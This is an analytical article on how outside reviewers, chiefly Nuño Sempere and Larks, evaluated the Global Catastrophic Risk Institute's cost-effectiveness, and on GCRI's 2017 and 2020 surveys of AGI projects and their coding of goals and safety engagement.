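# Nuño Sempere's 2021 review and the outside evaluation of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

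## What Sempere's 2021 review covered, and why it has no verdict on GCRI

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small nonprofit think tank that works on the risk of events that could seriously harm or destroy human civilization worldwide. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a Society for Risk Analysis conference. GCRI describes itself as a bridge between scholars and decision-makers in government and industry. It is a project of a larger charity, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs.

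Donors who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, have reason to ask about GCRI's cost-effectiveness, meaning the good it achieves per dollar. This differs from output per dollar, since a think tank can publish papers cheaply without changing anything.

In *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Nuño Sempere tried to find out whether questions of this kind could be answered with numbers. Sempere, then a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, posted the review on 24 June 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with limited resources. A shallow evaluation is a quick assessment based on public material and the reviewer's own judgement, without an audit or in-depth interviews. He assessed twelve organizations. GCRI is not one of them, and neither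 his footnotes nor the readers' comments discuss it.

| Organization | What it does | Sempere's main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) | Research on food supply after a catastrophe | Solid case for the work, doubts about execution |
| All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations | Advocacy in the UK Parliament | Promising and very cheap |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Research at Cambridge University | Too much work he did not value |
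| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Think tank at Georgetown University | Competent, probably valuable |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Outreach, policy work and grants | Unsure about the value of its policy work |
| LessWrong | Online forum | A lot of research for its staff size |
| Rethink Priorities (longtermist team only) | Research | Too small and new to judge |
| Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance | New governance group | Worth funding for two years, then looking again |
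| 80,000 Hours | Career advice | Valuable, unsure about expansion |
| Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) | Research on preventing extreme suffering | Not enthused by the agenda, unsure of impact |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Research at Oxford University | Thinks highly of it, but mostly on its status |
| Global Priorities Institute | Philosophy and economics at Oxford | Unsure how the work leads to impact |

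Sempere put the last three in an appendix because he was less sure of those evaluations.

### Why GCRI is absent

To keep the job manageable, Sempere "mostly" left out organizations that already appeared in the yearly reviews by Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compares AI safety groups' research with their budgets. GCRI was one of those organizations, which is probably why Sempere's review has no verdict on it. The EA Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute* (2020), a log of posts that users have tagged with the institute's name, lists a Larks review for every year from 2016 to 2021 but does not list Sempere's post.

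This is an inference, because Sempere never mentions GCRI and so gives no reason for leaving it out. His "mostly" also allowed for exceptions, since he evaluated FLI, CLR and FHI while noting that Larks had already covered work by all three. Still, the omissions fit the rule fairly well. In a footnote, he listed fourteen other organizations he could have evaluated, with a short comment on each. Several were "meta-organizations", which fund or support other groups. The footnote omits GCRI, but it also omits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, two AI safety groups that Larks had reviewed and Sempere did not.

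GCRI's small size may also have been a factor. When a commenter asked for a review of the Center for Reducing Suffering, Sempere hesitated because the group looked so small that he "would almost be evaluating individuals". But he wrote a full entry on a parliamentary group with two employees, so size alone cannot have ruled GCRI out.

There is no sign that Sempere wrote an entry on GCRI and later removed it. The version on his blog and a copy in his code repository have the same twelve entries as the Forum post, and no commenter mentions a missing one. The only addition he announced in the comments was another source for the CSER entry.

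The review cites Baum once, in its entry on FLI. Sempere discussed FLI's campaign for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and its video about "slaughterbots", which had reached a million views on YouTube. He then quoted a talk that Baum gave in 2018 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Baum said that important people in international security had received the video poorly, and that this made it harder for its makers to reach them. Sempere used the remark as evidence about FLI, so readers can't infer from it what he thought of Baum's own institute.

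### How the evaluations worked

Sempere's point of comparison was GiveWell, which estimates how much good health charities do per dollar. He had at first expected to produce estimates of the same kind with far wider margins. In his illustration, organization A produces between 1 and 10⁶ units of good per unit of resources, and organization B between 0.01 and 10³. The ranges overlap, yet a donor should still choose A. (On a logarithmic scale the midpoints are 1,000 for A and about 3 for B, so A looks some 300 times better.)

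Such ranges were hard to produce because an evaluator would first have to resolve or quantify the open questions about each organization, and then convert every result to a common unit. One candidate was the "quality-adjusted research project", a measure of how efficiently a group produces valuable research, but Sempere noted that equally good research in different fields can lead to very different outcomes. Another was the "microtopia", one millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist future. He did not reach numerical estimates that would allow a ranking.

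Sempere's entries follow a loose pattern. Each opens with an "epistemic status", a line on how far he trusted his own judgement. For 80,000 Hours, he wrote that he was deferring a lot to the organization's evaluation of itself. For FHI, he wrote that the section arguably should not exist, because the institute was too large to assess in a short time. Each entry then lists the questions one would have to answer to estimate the organization's impact, gives tentative answers, and usually ends with a short conclusion and a list of sources. He also recorded 27 predictions of his own on Foretold, a forecasting platform.

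The LessWrong entry shows how rough the numbers could be. Sempere assumed that 100 votes on posts represented two weeks of a researcher's work. Users cast about 40,000 votes on posts in 2020, which makes 800 researcher-weeks, or roughly 17 researcher-years. The site had the equivalent of about six full-time staff, so it seemed to produce well over one year of research per year of staff time. But votes measure attention, and the ratio measures output without estimating how much good the research did. Sempere himself noted that many of the posts might have appeared elsewhere if LessWrong hadn't existed.

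Sempere did not use a common rubric. He wondered afterwards whether he should have scored every group on the same criteria, such as leadership, the ability to identify talent and the importance of the problems it worked on. Michael Aird, who worked for two of the organizations under review, replied in the comments that separate questions made sense because the groups hope to do good, and can fail, in different ways. That seems right for understanding any one group, but without shared criteria, readers cannot compare the twelve conclusions with each other or work out how a thirteenth organization would have ranked.

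### The entry on CSER

The entry on CSER is the harshest and among the shortest. Sempere asked only how much of the centre's work has high value from a longtermist perspective. He skimmed the past research of the people on CSER's website and sorted them by "alignment", roughly whether they worked on things he considered valuable for the long-term future. He counted around 5 aligned researchers, around 4 he was uncertain about, around 14 he called "unaligned or unproductive", and 6 support staff. He concluded that CSER had a small group of strong researchers but that too large a share of the rest worked on things he did not particularly care about.

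By that count, 5 of 23 researchers, or 22%, were aligned. Moving all four uncertain cases into the aligned group would raise the share only to 39%, so his doubts about individuals hardly affect the result, which depends mainly on his criterion for alignment. He published no names and did not explain how he assigned people to each group. He also put "unaligned" and "unproductive" people in the same group, although a donor would have quite different concerns about a prolific scholar on a topic Sempere disliked and a scholar who published nothing. People who read a draft called the assessment "almost unfairly subjective", and he included their objection in the entry. He also invited readers to go through the team page and calculate a percentage based on their own values.

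In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at CLR, asked Sempere what he meant by labelling the entry "unmitigated inside view". Sempere answered that CSER's leaders presumably thought the centre worth their time and probably knew more about it than he did. He said he should perhaps have averaged his impression with theirs, but had not. Kokotajlo objected that the same was true of nearly every entry in the post. Sempere agreed, and said the point had struck him here "because the evaluation was so negative". He later also agreed with another commenter that the entry rested on his own ideas about which research directions were valuable, and that others might reasonably disagree.

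That reply is candid, but it means the count reflects one reader's priorities after a skim. Donors who value broad academic work on catastrophes could look at the same 23 people and reach the opposite conclusion.

### Questions about policy influence

Research groups that hope to influence governments pose a further difficulty, because the good they do depends on how officials use their research. Sempere discussed this most in his entries on CSET and the UK parliamentary group.

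Sempere asked whether the think tank CSET was gaining influence in the US policy community, whether that influence turned into actual policy, and whether the policy might do harm, for instance by feeding an AI arms race. He found the testimony that CSET's people had given to Congress thoughtful, but could not tell whether it had affected any decision. The testimony was also awkward to attribute to CSET, because one witness had described himself as working for OpenAI and another had given an affiliation at Oxford. The best direct evidence of an audience was two blog posts in which the security expert Bruce Schneier mentioned CSET's research, which shows only that a relevant expert had read it. Sempere proposed testing CSET's influence on policy by waiting until the end of Joe Biden's first term and seeing how many of its recommendations the government had carried out.

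In the meantime he relied on the judgement of Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that had given CSET $55 million in 2019 and another $8 million in early 2021. He wrote that without that continued funding, he would still have guessed that the work was valuable but would have been fairly unsure whether it was a comparatively good bet. Deferring to a funder that may hold private information is reasonable, but it is of very little use to a donor who wants a second opinion on that funder's choices.

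The parliamentary group was easier to assess because it was frank about its record. It said it had "not yet caused any actual changes to UK government policy". It had recruited 75 parliamentarians and successfully lobbied the House of Lords for a one-year special inquiry into how the country prepares for risks. In 2020 it had spent roughly $40,000 on one full-time employee. Longtermists did not yet have an ambitious set of proposals to put to Parliament, but Sempere viewed the group favourably because it would give them a head start of more than two years if they developed one later. Without the group, they would also have to learn how Parliament works and build up contacts there.

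He weighed this against two risks. Early, clumsy advocacy might put politicians off the ideas, which he thought unlikely, and the group might take the place of a better one, which worried him more. So he was willing to credit a policy group with influence it did not yet have, provided the cost was low and he could see how the influence might come about. He did not address the separate question of whether GCRI's research has changed any decisions.

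### Stated limits

Sempere warned readers not to take the evaluations too seriously or use them as they stood in real-world decisions, citing mistakes in his own earlier work. He had found two significant errors and about half a dozen minor ones in his post on 24 grants by the Long-Term Future Fund. In another post, on ten prize-winning Forum posts, he had made significant errors on at least three. At those rates, twelve entries would contain between one and four significant errors.

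At least one mistake came to light within days. ALLFED's own model gave about a 95% chance that extra money would do more good if spent on emergency foods than on reducing AI risk. Sempere got about 50% with his own inputs. David Denkenberger of ALLFED then explained in the comments how the model's figures combine. If a full-scale nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening and would cut humanity's long-term potential by 10%, and preparation would halve that damage, the gain is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. Sempere replied that he had probably mistaken the share of the war's damage that preparation could prevent for a share of humanity's whole future. He raised his upper estimate for that share from 5% to 15% in his spreadsheet but left the post unchanged. He still thought ALLFED's numbers were too high.

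When a reader asked how long the review had taken, Sempere guessed "two weeks to a month", not full-time, and said he hadn't recorded the time he spent on each organization. Even a full working month would average less than two days per organization. He told Aird that he wanted to see whether this sort of evaluation was possible and to learn more about the field. He said that guiding small donations was "not an aim I had", and that he hadn't aimed to hold the organizations to account either.

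Two years later, longtermist donors still had no regular evaluator. In the Forum post *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, Eevee (2023) asked why nobody had built them an equivalent of GiveWell. Larks answered that the yearly reviews had been an attempt at something similar but had grown into "a huge amount of somewhat painful work", and that it was never clear how many people they helped.

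## Reviews that compared GCRI's papers with its budget

Larks's yearly reviews, which are probably why Sempere skipped GCRI, include an outside judgment of it. Larks, who has a background in investment, started the reviews in 2016 because people had evaluated individual AI safety charities but nobody seemed to have compared them. Larks likened the work to that of GiveWell and of a securities analyst.

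### How Larks judged an organization

Each December, Larks read the papers on AI risk that an organization had published over roughly the past year, commented on each one, and compared the output with the organization's spending. Larks used this as a rough guide to average cost-effectiveness. Larks relied on judgement rather than a formula because, as Larks pointed out in 2016, nobody can directly measure how much a paper reduces the risk of catastrophe. In both 2017 and 2018 Larks admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". In judging a paper, Larks asked how much it added to existing thinking and whether someone else would have written it anyway.

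The other main number was runway, or how long an organization's cash and pledges would last at its planned spending rate. Larks used it to judge how urgently an organization needed funding. In 2018 Larks thought a year's reserves gave a charity plenty of time to raise more, but by 2021 the threshold had risen to about 18 months.

Several of these choices worked against GCRI. Larks counted papers and mostly ignored outreach, partly because it is hard to know whom to credit for outreach and partly because Larks believed progress would come from persuading AI researchers. That left out GCRI's work with decision-makers, which is central to what it does. GCRI's AI papers were mostly about strategy, and in 2018 Larks valued strategy papers less than before because fewer of them were changing Larks's mind. GCRI's papers on nuclear war and asteroids were also a problem because Larks was not an expert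 on either subject.

### The verdict from 2016 to 2021

Larks still liked GCRI, and singled out two papers in the 2016 review. In one, Baum argued that talk of an "AI arms race" hinders a culture of safety, and named the military and the car industry as possible sources of such a culture. Larks wrote that this paper had "significantly informed my own thinking". In the other, Barrett and Baum used a risk tree, a diagram of the events that could lead to a disaster, to study how superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe. Larks doubted that people in the AI industry would have written either paper.

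In 2017 GCRI's spending fell to about $117,000 as its grants from the US Department of Homeland Security ended. Larks called the figure "shockingly low considering their productivity".

The 2018 review has the fullest assessment, discussing nine works. Larks was again impressed by how much research GCRI produced for its budget. Larks seems to have most liked a paper on the long-term trajectories of civilization, which Baum wrote with thirteen co-authors. It sorts possible futures into four kinds: the status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and the settlement of space. Larks thought it had a strong claim to become the standard reference on the subject.

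Other papers fared less well. Baum, Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy had tried to put numbers on a disagreement about AI risk between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel. They broke the dispute into three statements, interpreted each man's views as probabilities for those statements, and then assigned their own probability to each man being right. Larks was puzzled by the last step. Suppose you give Bostrom a 60% chance of being right, and he puts some statement at 90% while Goertzel puts it at 20%. The combined figure is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 62%. By the law of total probability, that should simply be your own credence in the statement, so the calculation gives you back the opinion you started with. (It might still help people who hadn't worked out what their opinion was.)

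Larks's main worry that year was GCRI's size. Baum was the only researcher working full time, and he seemed to have done the large majority of the year's work. GCRI wanted to raise $1.5 million over three years, or about $500,000 a year, so that its three key staff could work full time, with some money left for hiring. Larks considered this a fairly low-risk way to grow, since the money would buy more hours from people already productive. AI Impacts, a similarly small group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, planned to grow by hiring new people, which Larks thought riskier. But Larks suspected that small organizations often owe their high output to their founders, and that this output falls back towards the average as they expand.

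Larks printed the final donation decisions in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could make up their own minds first. Decoded, they show a small donation to GCRI in 2016, a "significant" one in 2017 and another in 2018. Larks justified the 2018 donation by comparing GCRI with CSER, the Cambridge centre that Sempere later judged harshly. Both groups worked on a variety of risks and mainly produced strategy papers. Larks was not sure that GCRI had produced less in total than CSER, and GCRI's budget was far smaller. Readers can't fully check Larks's reasoning, because GCRI had also told Larks things in confidence that "may have affected my overall conclusion".

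Larks praised GCRI less after 2018. In 2019 Larks wrote that GCRI's output had slowed even though it had taken on a second full-time employee. GCRI attributed this partly to timing, since several pieces were due out soon, and partly to a decision to favour quality over quantity. In 2020 and 2021 Larks described GCRI's new staff and papers without saying whether the institute was still unusually productive. Larks donated to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 and didn't mention GCRI when explaining the choice. This is weak evidence of a lower opinion, since Larks left out most other groups too and warned of conflicts of interest that could affect any of the entries.

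The 2020 review included one measure that doesn't depend on Larks's taste, Riedel and Deibel's count of citations of AI safety research from 2016 to 2020. For "meta" (non-technical) work, GCRI came second and CSER third. By Larks's figures, GCRI spent about $977,000 in those five years, while CSER spent £2.4 million in the last three alone. Unlike a count of papers, citations show that other researchers used the work, though a few popular papers can account for much of a total.

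### Adam Gleave's grant

Another donor, Adam Gleave, reached a similar view as the winner of the 2017 donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations, and one of them, drawn at random, decides where the money goes. The winner then has good reason to do research that would not be worth the time for a small donation. Gleave gave some of the money to GCRI and some to AI Impacts.

Gleave was impressed by GCRI's work on nuclear war, which Larks described in the yearly reviews but did not feel qualified to judge. Gleave also recommended that GCRI focus more on quality and less on quantity, advice that Larks found plausible. GCRI replied, through Larks, that it was paying attention to the issue and had made institutional changes to address it. GCRI's explanation for its slower output in 2019 fits that reply, but the staff could also have simply been less productive. Larks did not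 assess whether the later papers were better, which would help distinguish between the two explanations.

GCRI also had support from someone who worked with both FHI and CSER, which competed with it for funding. In a comment on the 2017 review, this person urged donors to consider GCRI. The commenter wrote that Baum and his colleague David Denkenberger had been generous with their expertise, and that Baum had put people at the two larger institutes in touch with specialists in biosecurity, risk analysis and governance. A GCRI research associate had also given one of the best-received contributed talks at a recent conference. The commenter recommended a grant partly as an experiment, because GCRI had never had enough money to "show what they can do". This praise comes from a colleague, so it deserves some discount, but it describes help to other researchers that Larks's method could not capture.

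### Budget and reserves

According to the figures Larks collected, GCRI was very small and roughly tripled its spending in three years. The last three columns give the number of GCRI works that Larks discussed individually in each review, excluding a statement on the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol.

| Year | Spending | Cash and pledges | Runway | Works discussed | Mainly about AI | Spending per work |
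|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $170,000 | not given | not given | 2 | 2 | $85,000 |
| 2017 | $117,000 | not given | not given | 6 | 3 | $19,500 |
| 2018 | $140,000 | $280,000 | not given | 9 | 3 | $15,600 |
| 2019 | $250,000 | $310,000 | 1.2 years | 3 | 1 | $83,300 |
| 2020 | $300,000 | $600,000 | 1.5 years | 4 | 2 | $75,000 |
| 2021 | $415,000 | $600,000 | 1.7 years | 5 | 5 | $83,000 |

At the end of 2018, GCRI had $280,000, of which $250,000 had just come from one donor, Gordon Irlam. Larks hesitated to calculate a runway because GCRI hoped to expand so sharply. The money would have lasted two years at the old rate of spending but less than seven months at the planned rate.

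GCRI expanded more slowly than it had hoped. It spent $965,000 from 2019 to 2021, about two-thirds of the $1.5 million it had wanted for those years. It hired McKenna Fitzgerald as a project manager and research assistant in 2020 and Andrea Owe as a research associate in 2021. Robert de Neufville left at the end of 2021.

By then GCRI's finances were fairly comfortable. It held about as much money as a year earlier, so it must have raised roughly what it spent. The runway of 1.7 years assumes that spending would fall to $350,000 in 2022. At the 2021 rate, the money would have lasted a little over 1.4 years. Both figures are close to 18 months, the point beyond which Larks became sceptical of appeals for more money. But some of the money was set aside for particular uses. GCRI had told Larks in 2020 that its core operations had only about a year of runway, while its funds for outside collaborators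 would last longer.

In 2018, CSER had a budget of around $1 million, about 7 times GCRI's, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent $3.75 million, about 27 times as much as GCRI. MIRI's spending rose to $7.5 million in 2020 and stayed at a similar level in 2021. Large cryptocurrency donations that year helped bring its reserves to about $30 million, which was 5.2 years of runway and fifty times what GCRI held.

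CSER's later spending figures are less certain. Larks reported its 2019–20 spending as £854,000 in one review and its 2020 spending as $854,000 in the next, so the dollar sign is probably a mistake. The $1.3 million reported for 2021 may also be in pounds, but even in dollars it is more than three times GCRI's spending. Larks didn't consider runway very meaningful for CSER, because its grants were due to end at various dates up to mid-2024.

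### What a paper cost

The table appears to support Larks's fear about growth. GCRI spent about $15,600 per work discussed in 2018 and $83,000 per work discussed in 2021, more than five times as much.

Much of that gap comes from a change in which papers Larks counted. Six of the nine works in 2018 were mainly about subjects other than AI, including asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. All five in 2021 were about AI, because by then Larks was covering other risks "only very cursorily". For AI papers alone, the cost per paper is $46,700 in 2018 and $83,000 in 2021, which reduces the gap from more than fivefold to less than twofold.

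The 2021 count is also too low for AI. Larks listed papers led by people at other organizations separately rather than discussing them under GCRI. The sources for the 2021 review include at least three such AI papers that Baum co-authored: one on certifying AI systems, one on corporate governance, and one on systemic risks and sustainability. Adding them brings the total to eight AI papers at about $51,900 each, only 11% above the 2018 figure. The 2018 entry on GCRI has no separate list of such papers. Counting any papers GCRI published in 2021 on other risks would lower the average cost per paper further.

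Comparing two single years is risky. Three of the nine works from 2018 had appeared by early April, so GCRI must have paid for much of the research behind them out of the previous year's budget. Pooling the years evens this out. From 2016 to 2018 GCRI spent $427,000 and Larks discussed 17 works, or about $25,000 per work. From 2019 to 2021 it spent $965,000 and Larks discussed 12, or about $80,000 per work. Each period included eight AI papers, so counting only those gives $53,000 per paper in the first period and $121,000 in the second. Adding the three co-authored papers to the second period lowers its figure to $88,000.

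GCRI's output per dollar probably did fall, though likely by much less than fivefold. GCRI acknowledged the slowdown in 2019. It had also planned for some increase in cost, since it was trying to move part-time researchers into full-time jobs.

The same calculation gives odd results for the other groups. In 2018 Larks discussed eight CSER works, including a popular book and a modification that added superintelligence to the video game *Civilization V*. That is about $125,000 per work, eight times GCRI's figure. In 2021 Larks discussed four pieces from MIRI, or nearly $1.9 million per piece, but MIRI kept most of its research private, so the ratio is almost useless for judging how much research it did.

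### Why a cheap paper may be a poor buy

The good a research institute does per dollar is the product of papers per dollar, decisions changed per paper, and good done per changed decision. Larks's reviews give a rough idea of only the first. An $83,000 paper does more good per dollar than a $15,600 one if it is more than 5.3 times as likely to improve an equally important decision.

Counting papers also gives very different works equal weight. The fourteen-author paper on the future of civilization and a brief introduction to resilience each add one to the 2018 total. GCRI's budget did not cover the full cost of the first, since some co-authors worked at other institutes. It also isn't always clear which institute should get credit for a paper. In 2017, one reader asked Larks whether GCRI's count included papers by the prolific Yampolskiy.

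An organization can look worse on cost per paper after taking good advice. Gleave wanted GCRI to publish fewer, better papers. If it succeeded, its cost per paper would rise while its cost-effectiveness improved.

Donors also need to know an organization's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Larks addressed part of this by asking whether anyone else would have written a given paper. GCRI did well on that test in 2016, but a paper can pass it even if nobody needed the paper. Larks's ratio is also an average over money already spent, whereas a donor wants to know what the next $10,000 would achieve. In 2018, another $10,000 might have bought more of a proven researcher's time. By 2021, GCRI had well over a year of reserves, so the same donation might have made little immediate difference.

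Larks acknowledged most of these limits, and in the later reply to Eevee wrote that it was never clear how many people the reviews helped. Some readers did use them. One commenter wrote in 2017 that a yearly post in the giving season influenced their donations more than a year-round blog would. By 2021 Larks was spending more time collecting scattered facts and less analysing them, and was looking for a research assistant. Larks also asked readers to say whether the review had informed their giving.

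## GCRI's surveys of AGI projects

Two of GCRI's reports are easier to check than most of its work because they describe named organizations whose later history is known. Both try to list every project working toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) listed 45 projects. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72. The foundation of Gordon Irlam, who had supplied most of GCRI's reserves in 2018, paid for the update.

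Earlier surveys of AGI research had compared technical designs and picked out noteworthy examples. GCRI wanted facts relevant to risk and policy, where much of the debate was theoretical. In a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, for example, teams race to build AGI and can gain speed by skimping on safety. The danger rises if there are more teams, if each team cares more about its own AGI winning, or if the teams are closely matched. A survey can give rough evidence on all three by counting the projects and comparing their goals and sizes.

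### How the surveys worked

To qualify in 2020, a project had to be trying to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence, and to have shown some public sign of activity between 2018 and 2020, such as a paper or a website update. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, unless the projects explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They did this because there was too much deep learning research to examine project by project, and because experts disagreed about whether it could lead to AGI. They also set aside 39 projects that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.

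For both editions, GCRI searched the field's journal and conference proceedings, older survey papers and the web. In 2020 it also searched the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and used suggestions from readers of the first edition. It searched mainly in English.

The team then read what each project had published about itself and categorized the project on seven attributes, a procedure social scientists call coding.

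| Attribute | Possible codes | OpenAI in 2020 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Academic, government, nonprofit, private corporation, public corporation, none | Nonprofit and private corporation | It set up a "capped-profit" company in 2019 |
| Open code | Yes, on request, no | Yes | Its GitHub page |
| Military connections | Yes, no, unspecified | Unspecified | No evidence either way |
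| Country | One lead country, any number of partners | US, no partners | No source given |
| Stated goals | Humanitarian, intellectual, profit, transhumanist, ecological, animal welfare, unspecified | Humanitarian | It wanted AGI that "leads to a good outcome for humans" |
| Engagement with safety | Active, moderate, dismissive, unspecified | Active | Safe AGI was part of its mission, and it worked with DeepMind on safety |
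| Size | Five bands, from about 5 full-time staff or fewer to about 50 or more | Large | No source given |

Some of these codes mean less than they seem to. The team marked a project "yes" for open code if it had published any code related to its AGI work, even if it kept its main system private. OpenAI's entry includes a $1 billion investment from Microsoft but lists no profit goal, because the team counted only goals that projects stated outright.

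### What changed between 2017 and 2020

The rise from 45 projects to 72 mostly reflects better searching. Of the 39 projects new to the list, the team found 14 through Crunchbase, 11 through GitHub and one through a reader. The 2017 methods would have found only the other 13. Those 13 and the 33 projects still active from the first edition add up to 46, one more than in 2017.

Fitzgerald and colleagues dealt with this by rebuilding the 2017 list. They found that 24 of the "new" projects had already been active in 2017 and identified one more that had since stopped, which raised the 2017 total to 70. By that count, 13 projects disappeared over three years and 15 started. The table uses the 2020 coding rules for all three lists.

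| | 2017, first list | 2017, rebuilt list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Countries | 30 | 36 | 37 |
| In private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| In academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Some code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Humanitarian goals | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual goals | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 10 | 9 |

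The rebuilt list shows that the number of projects at private companies rose by about a fifth, whereas comparing the two original lists would suggest that it more than tripled. The fall in academic projects looks more likely to be real, and the team traced it mainly to project leaders retiring or moving to other work.

Six projects that were active in 2017 had no public presence until later. If the 2020 list misses a similar number, the true 2020 total was closer to 78, and the field grew a little faster than the table suggests.

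The first edition had missed many small projects but seems to have included the big ones. Of the 25 projects it missed, only one had more than about 15 full-time staff.

Small changes in the counts can also mislead. The number of projects with military connections fell from ten to nine because three became inactive and two Chinese government projects gained connections by working with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Most of the nine had only received military money for basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they noted that such a program would probably be secret.

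The US led 32 of the 72 projects and China led five. China had some part in nine projects, and the US was involved in six of those, which the team took as a sign of cooperation more than competition. That reading seems generous, because a branch office was enough to make a country a "partner". AIBrain, for example, counts as a link between the two countries because it has offices in Palo Alto and Shenzhen.

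### What the projects said about their goals

The 2020 edition's main finding on ethics is that companies tended to talk about helping humanity and academics about advancing knowledge. Of the 45 corporate projects, 26 (58%) stated a humanitarian goal. Of the 15 academic projects, 12 (80%) stated an intellectual one. A project could state both goals, so these two percentages can't be compared directly. But the individual entries show that at least seven of the academic projects stated no humanitarian goal, so at most 53% did, a smaller share than among companies.

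Only three projects stated a profit goal, although 45 were in for-profit corporations, and three corporate projects explicitly rejected profit as a goal. These counts reflect what projects said publicly, and companies can make a better impression on customers, recruits and regulators by talking about curing diseases than about making money. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that more projects could be seeking profit, and suggested interviews to learn more.

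The results also depend on how the coder read each statement, and some of the codes are hard to defend. The team coded Graphen, which sells AI to businesses, as humanitarian for wanting to "make an impact in real life". It gave the same code to Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, for saying that AI lets people "stretch our human intelligence". AIBrain stated nearly the same aim as Cyc, to "augment human intelligence", but the team coded it as intellectual.

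The safety codes have similar problems. The report rates Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small company, as "active" because the company described its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. It rates DeepBrainz, an Indian company, only as "moderate", although its main text credits DeepBrainz with a thorough discussion of long-term risks.

Larks also considered the coding partly subjective, but knew of nothing else like the survey. The team acknowledged this subjectivity, describing the results as "one take on AGI R&D" and citing sources for its codes so that readers could judge for themselves.

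The team changed 46 codes for the projects carried over from 2017: 22 because the projects had changed, 18 because the rules had, and six to correct errors or oversights. Six corrections is a small number for 33 projects with seven attributes each. But the methods section describes no test in which two people coded the same projects independently, which is the usual way to find out how much the codes depend on the coder. The leaders of some listed projects, including Ben Goertzel of SingularityNET and Marek Rosa of GoodAI, commented on drafts. They could catch factual mistakes, but they also had an interest in how the report described them.

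### What the projects said about safety

In 2020 the team rated 18 projects as active on safety, 12 as moderate and 4 as dismissive. It could not find a position for the other 38. Fitzgerald and colleagues took this as strong evidence of widespread neglect but acknowledged that some projects might work on safety without saying so.

They also singled out academics for having done relatively little, but the survey included few purely academic projects. Among purely corporate projects, 19 of 42 (45%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 5 of 13 (38%) purely academic ones. If the team had moved a single academic project from "unspecified" to "moderate", the academic share would have been 46%, higher than the corporate share. Given how loosely the team assigned some of these codes, the survey doesn't establish a difference between the two groups.

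Every project also counts equally in these totals. Some were one person's hobby, while the largest had more than 100 full-time staff. Nearly three-quarters fell into the two smallest size bands, so the finding that most projects were not active on safety is largely about very small projects. DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the four projects rated as large, were active on safety. A policymaker worried about who might build AGI would learn more from those two entries than from the overall percentage.

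### How the lists look in 2026

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both editions included OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, but they came out before former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

The other two large projects in 2020 were Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, which tried to simulate brains and were both based in Lausanne, Switzerland. The European Commission had committed about $1 billion to the Human Brain Project over ten years from 2013. The team used a project's size as a proxy for its ability to build AGI, but had warned that size might be a misleading guide. Two of the four large projects later became leading AI developers, but neither of the brain simulation projects did.

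Many of the smaller projects have had little influence on the field. GCRI took projects' claims at face value, so its surveys included many that lacked the capacity to achieve their aims. Twelve of the 45 projects from 2017 were inactive by 2020, including Maluuba, a Canadian company that Microsoft bought and dissolved. The 2020 list also has several companies with bold plans. Kimera had announced "the first commercially deployable artificial general intelligence technology" in 2016, and ORBAI intended to reach AGI by 2025, but neither is a leading developer now.

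The treatment of deep learning has mattered most. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape "would look substantially different" from the one they had described. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all build their models with deep learning. The 2020 list includes OpenAI and Google's DeepMind only because both had openly said they wanted to build AGI. An equally capable lab that kept quiet about its aims would have been left out. The team excluded Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups, because it focused on narrow AI, although it had done some AGI work with DeepMind. The team also searched Amazon, Apple and five other large technology companies and found no AGI projects.

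The surveys were good at finding large organizations that had announced an interest in AGI. They were much less useful for judging which technical approach would succeed, but the team had not set out to judge that.

GCRI does not seem to have produced a third edition. On his personal website, Baum (2026) lists the 2017 survey and "a 2020 follow-up" among his earlier work, and GCRI's *Publications* includes no later edition. There does not appear to be a newer worldwide list with the same scope. Wang (2007), who leads one of the projects GCRI surveyed, gives a technical overview of AGI projects in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction last updated in February 2026. Other researchers have used public sources to map work toward general AI only in China.

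### Who has used the surveys

The 2017 edition has found a fair number of readers. Its page on SSRN, a site where researchers share papers, records 7,131 downloads.

Academics have cited both editions, mostly for background. A review of research on AGI safety cited the 2017 survey as an inventory of projects and their attitudes to ethics and safety. A comparison of AGI research in the US and China made more substantial use of the 2017 survey, drawing case studies from the 45 projects it listed. A later article on the ethics of AGI cited the 2020 edition to show that companies, governments and militaries, as well as universities, back AGI projects.

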